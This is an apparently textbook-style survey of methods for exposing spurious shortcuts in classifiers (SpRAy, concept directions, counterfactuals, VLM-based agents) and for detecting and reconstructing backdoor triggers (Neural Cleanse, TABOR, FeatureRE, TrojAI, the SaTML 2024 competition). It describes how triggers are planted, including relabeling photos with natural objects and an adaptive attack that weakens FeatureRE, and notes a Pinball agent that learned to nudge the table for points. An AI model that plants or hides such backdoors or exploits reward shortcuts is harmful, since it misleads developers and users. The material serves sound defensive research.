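The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, since people rarely look through thousands of training photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. Removing it clearly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

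Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans read the faces of the people asking the questions, and could not answer when he could not see them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in a network that played the Atari game Pinball. After long training, its heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a high-scoring switch.

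Medical imaging has more serious cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied pneumonia-screening networks using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Such networks can learn to recognise which hospital took an X-ray and use that to predict pneumonia, because pneumonia is more common in some hospitals' data than in others'.

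In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used saliency maps to find suspicious features in networks that detect COVID-19. One was the laterality marker, which shows the left or right side of the patient. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The maps also often highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray raised the predicted odds.

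Researchers came to suspect the source tag and the laterality marker by looking at heatmaps, then confirmed each suspicion by editing an image. Such edits are easy once a developer has a candidate feature, but finding one is harder because someone has to look at the right heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe expert inspection of individual heatmaps as laborious and costly.

### Clustering the heatmaps

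Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups, so a person has to inspect only a few images from each group.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the later steps faster and more stable.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another.
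4. Use these similarities to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
5. Inspect the clusters, especially the odd ones, and decide whether each shows a valid way to recognise the class.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the calculation. One common measure of the similarity of heatmaps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

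which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. The user chooses σ, which controls how fast the similarity falls. Let S be the matrix of all the similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. SpRAy computes the eigenvectors of

L = I − D⁻¹S

that have the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can group the heatmaps by those coordinates.

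The eigenvalues also indicate how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps mark the horse and two mark the corner, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. L then has the eigenvalue 0 twice and the eigenvalue 1 four times. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, shows that there are two groups. Real heatmaps produce smaller jumps, so the number of groups is less certain.

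SpRAy separated four ways in which the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses. In one cluster, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking tall and wide heatmaps to the same shape puts it in different places.

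SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had large gaps, which suggested that the network used several distinct strategies. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs at the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The padding finding is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse tags are, because people had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding.

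Developers no longer need to write the software for this themselves. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three connected packages. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the clusters next to the original images in a web browser.

### Searching inside the network

Clustering pixel heatmaps works best when the spurious feature is always in about the same place. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with photographs of skin lesions. Some contain rulers, hair or sticking plasters, and Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some photographs of melanoma. They trained a network to classify the lesions and then ran SpRAy on the melanoma class. The photographs with black circles formed a cluster, but those with rulers stayed scattered.

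The rulers did form a cluster when Pahde and colleagues used relevance scores from an inner layer rather than from the pixels. LRP computes these scores as it works backward from the output to the input. For each channel of the layer, they kept only the highest score anywhere in the image, so a ruler's position made no difference.

A developer can also cluster the network's units instead of the images. A method called DORA finds the inputs that activate each unit most strongly and measures how much the other units respond to them. It places units that respond to similar inputs close together, and a person inspects the outliers. In the skin network, DORA found units for rulers and for white hair. Pahde and colleagues instead compared units by when they were relevant to the prediction, and the outliers included units for rulers and for a bluish tint.

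Looking for outliers can fail when a spurious feature is very common. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images of the digestive tract and static noise to heart recordings, and these features did not always stand out as outliers among the units. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) instead look for the typical ways a network recognises a class. The method fits several overlapping normal distributions to the relevance scores inside the network and treats the average of each as a prototype. Pahde and colleagues also added extra brightness to chest X-rays, which was hard to see among the units but which PCX and SpRAy easily revealed.

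Together, the methods found every spurious feature in the study, but Pahde and colleagues had planted some of these features, and other researchers had already documented several more. A developer who did not know what to expect would have to try several methods and judge many odd clusters. Some would be harmless, because a network may have a valid strategy that it seldom uses. Pahde and colleagues therefore want medical experts to review the results.

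Once an expert has confirmed a few affected images, the rest are easier to find. Pahde and colleagues fit a concept direction h to the confirmed images and score every other image x by

s(x) = hᵀa(x),

where a(x) holds the activations in the chosen layer. The expert inspects the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the developer fits the direction again. Concept directions usually separated affected from clean images better than single units did. The search also found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. It belongs to a larger procedure called Reveal2Revise, which finds a spurious feature, models it, corrects the network and evaluates it again.

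Another way to search is with counterfactual explanations, in which a generative model changes an image slightly until the classifier gives a different answer, and a person looks at what has changed. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiles in watermarked photographs, in which the watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. One counterfactual changed the mouth to a smile, but another left the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder, which suggested that the classifier relied on the watermark.

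The altered image has to remain realistic. Otherwise the search may find an adversarial example, in which faint noise changes the answer without revealing any recognisable feature. Only one feature should change at a time, or the person cannot tell which one mattered. Delzer and Bender use Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which can produce several counterfactuals for one image. It blocks directions of change that it has already used, so each new counterfactual has to change something else.

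### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can't tell from successful discoveries how many spurious features the same methods missed, so they plant a fault and check whether explanations expose it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 with the network that learned to tell sky from bamboo instead of birds from dogs. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, to compare heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that assigned all the importance to the background.

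Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues also weighted the mask by each method's heatmap of the background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so adding the animal changed the heatmaps fairly little. The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault, at least for experimenters who knew to look at the background.

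In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. With heatmaps from the input gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for a faulty one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the faulty network's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

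Heatmaps did worse on mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on the bird and dog photographs after mislabelling 10 percent of them. They compared its heatmaps for the mislabelled photographs with those of a network trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly have picked out the mislabelled photographs. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows which pixels affect the output but not whether the label is right, and a network that has memorised a dog as a bird may still rely on the pixels that show the dog.

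Participants did reject the network trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but their stated reasons show that they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions rather than its heatmaps. A method that scores training examples is better suited to finding wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the training labels and showed that influence functions helped to find the flipped ones.

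### A test of the unknown case

The experimenters knew about the fault involving the sky and bamboo. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user doesn't know of the fault. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

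To confirm that a network relied on the added signal c, they calculated a spurious score. Let j be the class that had the signal in training, and f(x) the class that the network chooses for image x. The score is

P(f(x ⊕ c) = j | f(x) ≠ j),

the share of images from outside the chosen class that move into it when the signal is added. This is much like the attack success rate of a backdoor. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

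They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network. The table gives the range of similarities for the tag across the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. An ideal map marks only the tag. The table leaves out guided backpropagation, which scored higher in every row.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Spurious network on a tagged image; ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 |
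| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Spurious and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Normal and spurious networks on a tagged image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map (high is bad) | Normal network on a tagged image; ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the normal network's heatmaps matched the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious network's did. A developer could not have told from the heatmap alone which network was faulty. That is a good reason to test every suspicion with an edited image, as in the horse and COVID-19 studies.

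The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal the fault. Yet similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak on their scale, so the two networks' heatmaps differed quite a lot. Two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and a developer usually has no second network for comparison. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but the scores only weakly support it.

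Blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even in images that contained it. Concept sensitivity (TCAV) detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them by name, and it was less prone to false alarms, but it also struggled with blur. When the experimenters tested only ordinary clinical concepts, its results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a tagged test image, but the user had to choose a tagged test image first.

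Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings, with asterisks for statistically significant results.

| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
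|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. The explanations were still of some use to the others. Without a warning, participants who saw no explanation gave the spurious network a median rating of 4, while those who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3. But a 3 is neutral, and a developer with a neutral view of a faulty network may well release it. Participants with influence functions also gave the normal network a 3, so they were probably more doubtful in general, not better at spotting the fault.

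### Which images should a developer inspect?

A heatmap explains one output for one image. If the image has no tag, the network has to use other features, which may well be the right ones, and the heatmap marks those. Even a badly faulty network can therefore produce normal-looking heatmaps for most images.

Idahl and colleagues took a dataset of sentences from film reviews, removed every negative sentence that contained the word "movie", and trained a language model on the rest to classify sentences as positive or negative. On test sentences containing the word, its accuracy was 47.5 percent, no better than guessing. The fault was easy to see in explanations of those sentences, because integrated gradients marked "movie" as evidence for a positive review. Explanations of other sentences showed nothing unusual.

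Fewer than 3.3 percent of the sentences contained the word, so a developer who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has at most a 49 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 90 for a 95 percent chance. The horse tags were much easier to find. A fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so ten chosen at random would include at least one tagged photograph 89 percent of the time.

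Idahl and colleagues complain that many evaluations skip this problem by showing people only examples that contain the fault. This makes explanations look more useful than they are. The cause-for-concern measure goes to the other extreme, since it assumes that the developer has only clean images. In practice, any spurious feature the network learned must be present in the training data. Developers should therefore search the training data as well as the test data if they have it, though someone who has downloaded a finished network often doesn't.

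Clustering is one answer to the problem, as Idahl and colleagues suggest. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, clusters the heatmaps, and shows a person examples from each cluster, so the person sees examples of a rare feature if it forms its own cluster. Counterfactual search can also help, because it can add the spurious feature to an image that lacks it, but only if the generative model has learned to generate that feature.

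In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a demanding test of clustering. For most tasks they used only 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of class and spurious feature made up 1 percent of the data. They checked how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to these rare groups belonged there. Some datasets appear in the table in two versions, which differ in how the spurious feature is distributed between the classes. The follicle images came from an existing medical dataset with larger rare groups.

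| Task | Spurious feature | Correct images in SpRAy's rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is the small square bright or dark? | Background brightness | 82–100% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital | 73–82%, with one class unusable in one version |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 63–76% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 20–58%, with one version unusable |
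| Is the person blond? | Gender | No usable clusters |

The clusters got worse as the spurious feature became more complex. The poor result for watermarks surprised Delzer and Bender, since the horse tags were a kind of watermark too. However, a horse photograph either had a tag or did not, whereas every face had a watermark that varied only in opacity. The rare groups were also very small, so SpRAy may do better with more data.

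Even the usable clusters took a lot of work, because standard clustering algorithms almost never produced them and Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the boundaries by hand in ViRelAy. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last layers worked best for most of the other tasks. Delzer and Bender could recognise a good result because they knew the spurious feature, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have done the same. This is a more serious problem for finding unsuspected features than the percentages in the table.

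On the faces, heatmaps that were easy to interpret sometimes led to poor clusters, while rougher ones worked well on the squares. SpRAy needs heatmaps that are similar within a group and different between groups, whether or not people find them convincing.

Some of the groupings that Delzer and Bender count as failures may reveal unsuspected features. In the cancer images, SpRAy grouped a few images that had a black bar across them, and in their sample the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. In the blond and non-blond faces, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. These groups were a distraction for Delzer and Bender, who wanted labels for features they had already chosen, but a developer looking for an unsuspected feature would want to see them. The study did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

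### Letting a language model name the feature

With a cluster or a heatmap, a person still has to work out what the marked images have in common. Several recent systems use vision-language models, which process both images and text, for this task.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that investigates a vision model by experiment. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works in a loop. It can query the vision model, find the images that model scores highest, and generate or edit images.

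1. Propose a feature that the vision model may rely on, such as a classroom for recognising teachers.
2. Test the idea by changing that feature in images and recording the scores.
3. Generate new images of the object, some with the feature and some without.
4. Check whether the vision model scores the first set clearly higher. If it doesn't, revise the idea and start again.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. When the new images did not fit this explanation, the agent changed it to a child interacting with the bear. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, and usually for two to four.

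The agent found that the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds. It also found that a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. According to Li and colleagues, nobody had reported these dependencies before. The agent's experiments don't require heatmaps, so its findings don't depend on choosing a faithful attribution method. However, the experiments use generated images, and the generator may have changed more than the intended feature.

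Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of known dependencies, and it did significantly better with the final check than without it. Each test model combined an object detector with a detector for a second feature, and reduced the object's score when the second feature was missing. Such a simple rule is probably easier to discover than the dependencies of a trained network that uses many features at once. But language models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current agent would probably do better.

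Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unsuspected associations in models that search for images by text. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention. SPELUNKA then compares the k images that the search model ranks highest with the whole collection. For each item e,

Δ(e) = share of the top k images with e − share of all images with e.

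When Parent and colleagues used a model called AIMV2 to search a set of portraits for "person", the results over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. To check that such associations came from the search models and not from that set, they repeated the search on other portraits. The association had the same direction in 14 of the 15 cases they could compare.

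The mistakes in the captions need not ruin the result. Suppose the captions mention e for a share α of the images that contain it, and for a share β of those that don't. The expected value of the measured difference is (α − β) times the true difference, so it has the right sign whenever α is greater than β. This assumes that α and β are the same for the top images as for the rest. If the caption model describes smiling people in more detail, for example, and the search model also ranks them higher, the result could be misleading.

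*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes Detect, a system that decides whether a feature is relevant to the task, which neither the agent nor SPELUNKA does. Detect changes one feature of an image at a time and gives a vision-language model the original image, the altered image and a mask of the difference. The vision-language model judges whether the change is relevant or spurious, and Detect takes a majority vote over several images. The vision-language model's knowledge of the task limits how accurate these judgements can be, which could be a problem with specialised medical images.

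Some systems of this kind cannot find a feature that nobody suspected. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to describe a classifier's mistakes in terms such as "metallic" and "ears". For each class, it compares how strongly correctly classified and misclassified images match these concepts. But the user has to supply the list of concepts, so the method would miss a source tag unless the user had listed it.

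SPELUNKA doesn't need such a list, but it can find only features described in the captions. A caption might well include a smile or a crosswalk, but is much less likely to include the plain blue padding at the edge of an aeroplane photograph.

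## How are backdoor triggers found in image and security classifiers?

Unlike a spurious feature, a backdoor trigger is usually missing from all the data the developer has, especially if someone else trained the network. But a trigger sends almost any input to one label, which is a stronger effect than most spurious features have, and the developer can search for that effect. If the developer has an input that contains the trigger, an attribution method may be able to show where the trigger is. Otherwise the developer must reconstruct the trigger or look for traces of the backdoor in how the network responds to clean inputs.

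### Marking the trigger in a suspicious input

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, measured how much a trigger changes a heatmap. The test used one clean network, one backdoored network and 100 images, each with and without the trigger. For the attacker's target class, adding the trigger changed the backdoored network's heatmaps by 8.52 percent on average, and the clean network's by 0.12 percent. For the image's original class, the changes were 0.63 percent in the backdoored network and 0.08 percent in the clean one.

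Adding the trigger therefore changes the heatmap for the target class strongly only when the network has learned the trigger. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one pair of networks. The comparison also requires a clean copy of the image, which a developer with a suspicious image may not have, and a large change does not prove that the heatmap marks the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested whether heatmaps from seven attribution methods highlight backdoor triggers. They planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, with triggers that varied in size, position, colour, shape and texture. For each method, they drew a box around the region that the heatmap highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They also replaced the contents of the box with the original pixels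 and counted how often the network returned to the correct label, which they call the recovering rate.

A method can score low on one of these measures and high on the other. For a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner of the image, GradCAM had an average overlap of 0.16 on one network but a recovering rate of 100 percent. A 50-by-50-pixel box containing the whole trigger would have this overlap, because 400/2,500 is 0.16. Such a box is good enough for cleaning the image but locates the trigger only roughly.

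No method had the best overlap in every test. LIME had the highest recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one target label and on 14 of the 18 with eight target labels. It did worse on large triggers. On VGG-16, its recovering rate fell from 98 percent for corner triggers 20 pixels wide to 60 percent for those 60 pixels wide. Heatmaps often marked only part of a large trigger, and the rest could still cause the error. In one example, a thin remnant of a small trigger was enough to cause it. A developer therefore cannot assume that deleting the marked region makes an image safe.

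In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. They pasted small trigger patches onto 100 images and measured the correlation between each method's heatmap and a mask of the patch. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks they tested. Five other methods, including the input gradient and LIME, were slightly better on average.

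Occlusion may have had an advantage because it moves a square across the image and the triggers were compact patches. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion works poorly on very small features, large features and sets of features. Integrated gradients did not beat the edge detector on average, although it was among the best methods for images in He and colleagues' trend tests. A method can pass those tests even if most of its heatmap lies outside the trigger.

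### Looking for traces in clean inputs

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, detect backdoored networks without needing a triggered input. They observed that the units that respond to a trigger also respond to some ordinary features, so an attribution method should give these units high scores when it explains how strongly a clean image supports the attacker's target class. The attribution is counterfactual because it explains a class that the network did not choose. The method has four steps.

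1. For each class, compute the attributions of the units in the second-to-last layer on clean images, and rank the units.
2. Raise the activations of the units in that order, and record the network's accuracy on clean images as more units are excited.
3. Repeat this for every class. In a backdoored network, accuracy should collapse after only a few units for the target class.
4. Give all the accuracy curves to a second network, which has learned from many known examples to tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

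Sikka and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.95 for classifiers of handwritten digits, and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on three successive sets of traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The later sets contained more architectures and more kinds of trigger. In the second set, the method did better on polygon triggers (0.83) than on colour filters that affect the whole image (0.65).

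The choice of attribution method made little difference. Replacing integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the activation raised the AUC by 0.01 on three of the four datasets and lowered it by 0.06 on the fourth. The detection method needs attributions that rank roughly the right units near the top, and the second network can probably compensate for some errors. However, the detection method needs hundreds of example networks for training and does not show what the trigger looks like.

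*TrojanZoo* includes a simpler detector, NeuronInspect, which looks for unusual features in the heatmaps of clean images. Its average score stayed below the usual threshold for flagging a backdoor in all eight attacks that Pang and colleagues tried. Even when a trigger greatly changes a model's heatmaps, then, the heatmaps of images without the trigger may be of little use for detecting the backdoor.

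### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the trigger, based on the assumption that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label. Making a network classify every image as "bullfrog" should require changing much of each image if the network has no backdoor, but only a small patch if it has a backdoor for that label.

For each label y, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern t that solve

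min over m, t of (1/N) Σ_x L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ‖m‖₁.

The sum runs over N clean images x, f is the network, L is the loss, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The image stays the same where the mask is 0 and is replaced by the pattern where the mask is 1. The first term is small when adding the pattern makes the network label the images y. The second term is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much that size counts. The developer keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the mask and the pattern.

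Every label has some pattern that works, so the method compares the sizes of the masks. Let s_y be the mask size for label y. The anomaly index is

|s_y − median(s)| / median_j |s_j − median(s)|,

and a label is suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose the masks for five labels cover 10, 50, 54, 60 and 62 pixels. The median is 54, and the distances from it are 44, 4, 0, 6 and 8, with a median of 6. The first label has an index of 44/6, or about 7.3, so it is the likely target. The others have indices below 1.4.

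Real cases are less clear. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the average index for the target label was 3.08 for BadNets, the basic attack, but 1.66 for an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together. The outlier test also has few values to compare when there are few labels. On the first TrojAI set, whose networks had five classes each, Sikka and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.50 for Neural Cleanse, no better than guessing.

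TABOR narrows the search by adding further penalties to the objective that discourage large or scattered patterns. The gain was small in *TrojanZoo*, where TABOR's average index was 3.26 for BadNets and 1.89, still below the threshold, for the joint attack. According to Casper and colleagues, TABOR's developers recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

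The search may also find a small mask in a network where nobody planted a backdoor, such as a pattern of adversarial noise that sends most images to one label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes "natural trojans", which networks develop by learning shortcuts such as the association between cows and grass. A developer who wants a safe network should repair these weaknesses too, but could mistake them for evidence that the supplier was dishonest.

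### Triggers without a fixed pattern

An attacker can use a trigger that has no fixed pattern of pixels, such as a colour filter, a slight warping of the image, or a pattern that differs from image to image. A small mask cannot represent these triggers, so Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, search the network's activations as well as its input.

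They split the network at its last convolutional layer into a lower part A and an upper part B, so that f(x) = B(A(x)). Their method, FeatureRE, rests on the fact that a trigger works whatever else is in the image. Certain units should therefore take nearly the same values on all triggered images, even when the pixels differ. FeatureRE trains a network F that transforms clean images, and a mask m that selects units, to solve

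min over F, m of L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t), y),

where t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images. The objective replaces the selected activations of a clean image with their average values on transformed images, and tests whether the network then chooses label y.

To prevent trivial solutions, the transformed image must stay close to the original, the selected activations must vary little across transformed images, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the resulting trigger sends more than 80 percent of inputs to the label.

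Wang and colleagues tested it on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger. The table gives the share of networks that each method classified correctly. The first three methods are earlier and search for triggers in the input.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
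| Image filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

Guessing would correctly classify about 50 percent of networks as backdoored or clean. K-arm made no errors on fixed-patch triggers but labeled every network with an image-filter trigger as clean. FeatureRE did well on all four kinds of trigger, using ten clean images per class. When an attacker who knew the method trained the network to mix trigger and ordinary features, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65 percent. That attack also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.34 to 87.36 percent, which a customer might notice.

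The selected units can also be used to repair a network. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these units' activations, which reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76 to 0.26 percent and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

### Malware and program code

Most of this work is about images, whose pixels can change gradually, but security classifiers often take discrete inputs. In He and colleagues' backdoored PDF malware detector, for example, all 135 features were 0 or 1, and the trigger set 4 of them. When triggered files were available, the input gradient identified those 4 features fairly well.

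Without a triggered file, the developer has to search for a combination of features. There are about 13 million ways to choose 4 features out of 135 and 16 ways to set the values of those 4, which gives about 212 million possible triggers of that size. A developer could test them all on a fast classifier, but the number grows quickly with the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse avoids such a search by following gradients through blends of image and pattern, but a PDF file can't partly have a feature, so the developer would have to round the result and check that it still works.

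The result must also correspond to a file someone could make, because an attacker cannot use a combination of features that no working PDF has, even if it fools the classifier. Program code has a similar constraint. He and colleagues met it by making the trigger in their vulnerability detector a loop that never runs, which changes the text the classifier reads but not what the program does. A search that ignored these constraints could report many patterns that no attacker could use.

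### Can people recognise a reconstructed trigger?

A detector can flag a backdoored network without identifying the trigger, but a person must recognise the trigger to understand the fault. To test whether people could do this, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers of three types in one ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes.

| Type | Triggers | How the trigger appears | Attack success rate |
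|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A small picture pasted into the image | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole image takes on the texture | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | The object is already in the photograph | 31–43% |

The natural-feature triggers are the most realistic. To plant the fork trigger, Casper and colleagues relabeled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada". They altered no pixels, so this backdoor closely resembles a spurious feature that a network learns by accident. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class. The green star, for instance, made the network classify wallets as orangutans.

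Nine synthesis methods then tried to reconstruct the triggers without access to any images that contained them.

- TABOR searched for a mask and a pattern.
- Four versions of feature visualisation synthesised images that strongly activated either the output unit for the target class or units inside the network.
- Adversarial patches came from adjusting pixels until the patch sent images to the target class.
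- Two methods, called robust feature-level adversaries, made patches by adjusting an image generator. The patches therefore tended to look more like real things.
- SNAFUE started from such patches and searched 265,457 pieces of natural images for those that produced similar activations in the network. It then kept the ten that fooled the network best.

A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all of them. For each of the 12 triggers, participants chose from eight possible answers, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time.

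*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single method led participants to the right answer 49 percent of the time. If participants guessed at random whenever they did not recognise a trigger, this means they recognised it in about 42 percent of cases. The group that saw all the methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method succeeded on the style triggers. SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation, and the methods that used an image generator did best on average, while TABOR was among the worst.

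Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that single units also respond to irrelevant features.

The test was easier than real debugging in some ways. Participants had a list of possible answers, the target class was known, and planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects. But participants saw only a few pictures and could not test their ideas on the network. A developer who thinks a picture shows a fork can paste forks into other images and check whether the network's output changes.

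### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues also planted four secret triggers in the same network, each a natural feature. Participants in the 2024 competition knew the target classes and could use any method to find the triggers. Two of the five entries identified all four.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
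| Prototype Generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FEUD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SNAFUE | Yes | No | No | No |

TextCAVs uses concepts described in text rather than synthesising an image. It extends concept sensitivity (TCAV), which normally needs example images of every concept, by learning a linear map from CLIP's text representations to the activations of the network under test. A word such as "carrot" is then enough to produce a concept direction.

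A network's drum class may be sensitive to many words that are legitimately related to drums. TextCAVs filters these out by subtracting the sensitivity of an ordinary ImageNet network and keeping the words with the largest difference. A language model generated the initial word list by naming things similar to each ImageNet class. The automatic search would miss a trigger that isn't on that list, though a person can add words at any time.

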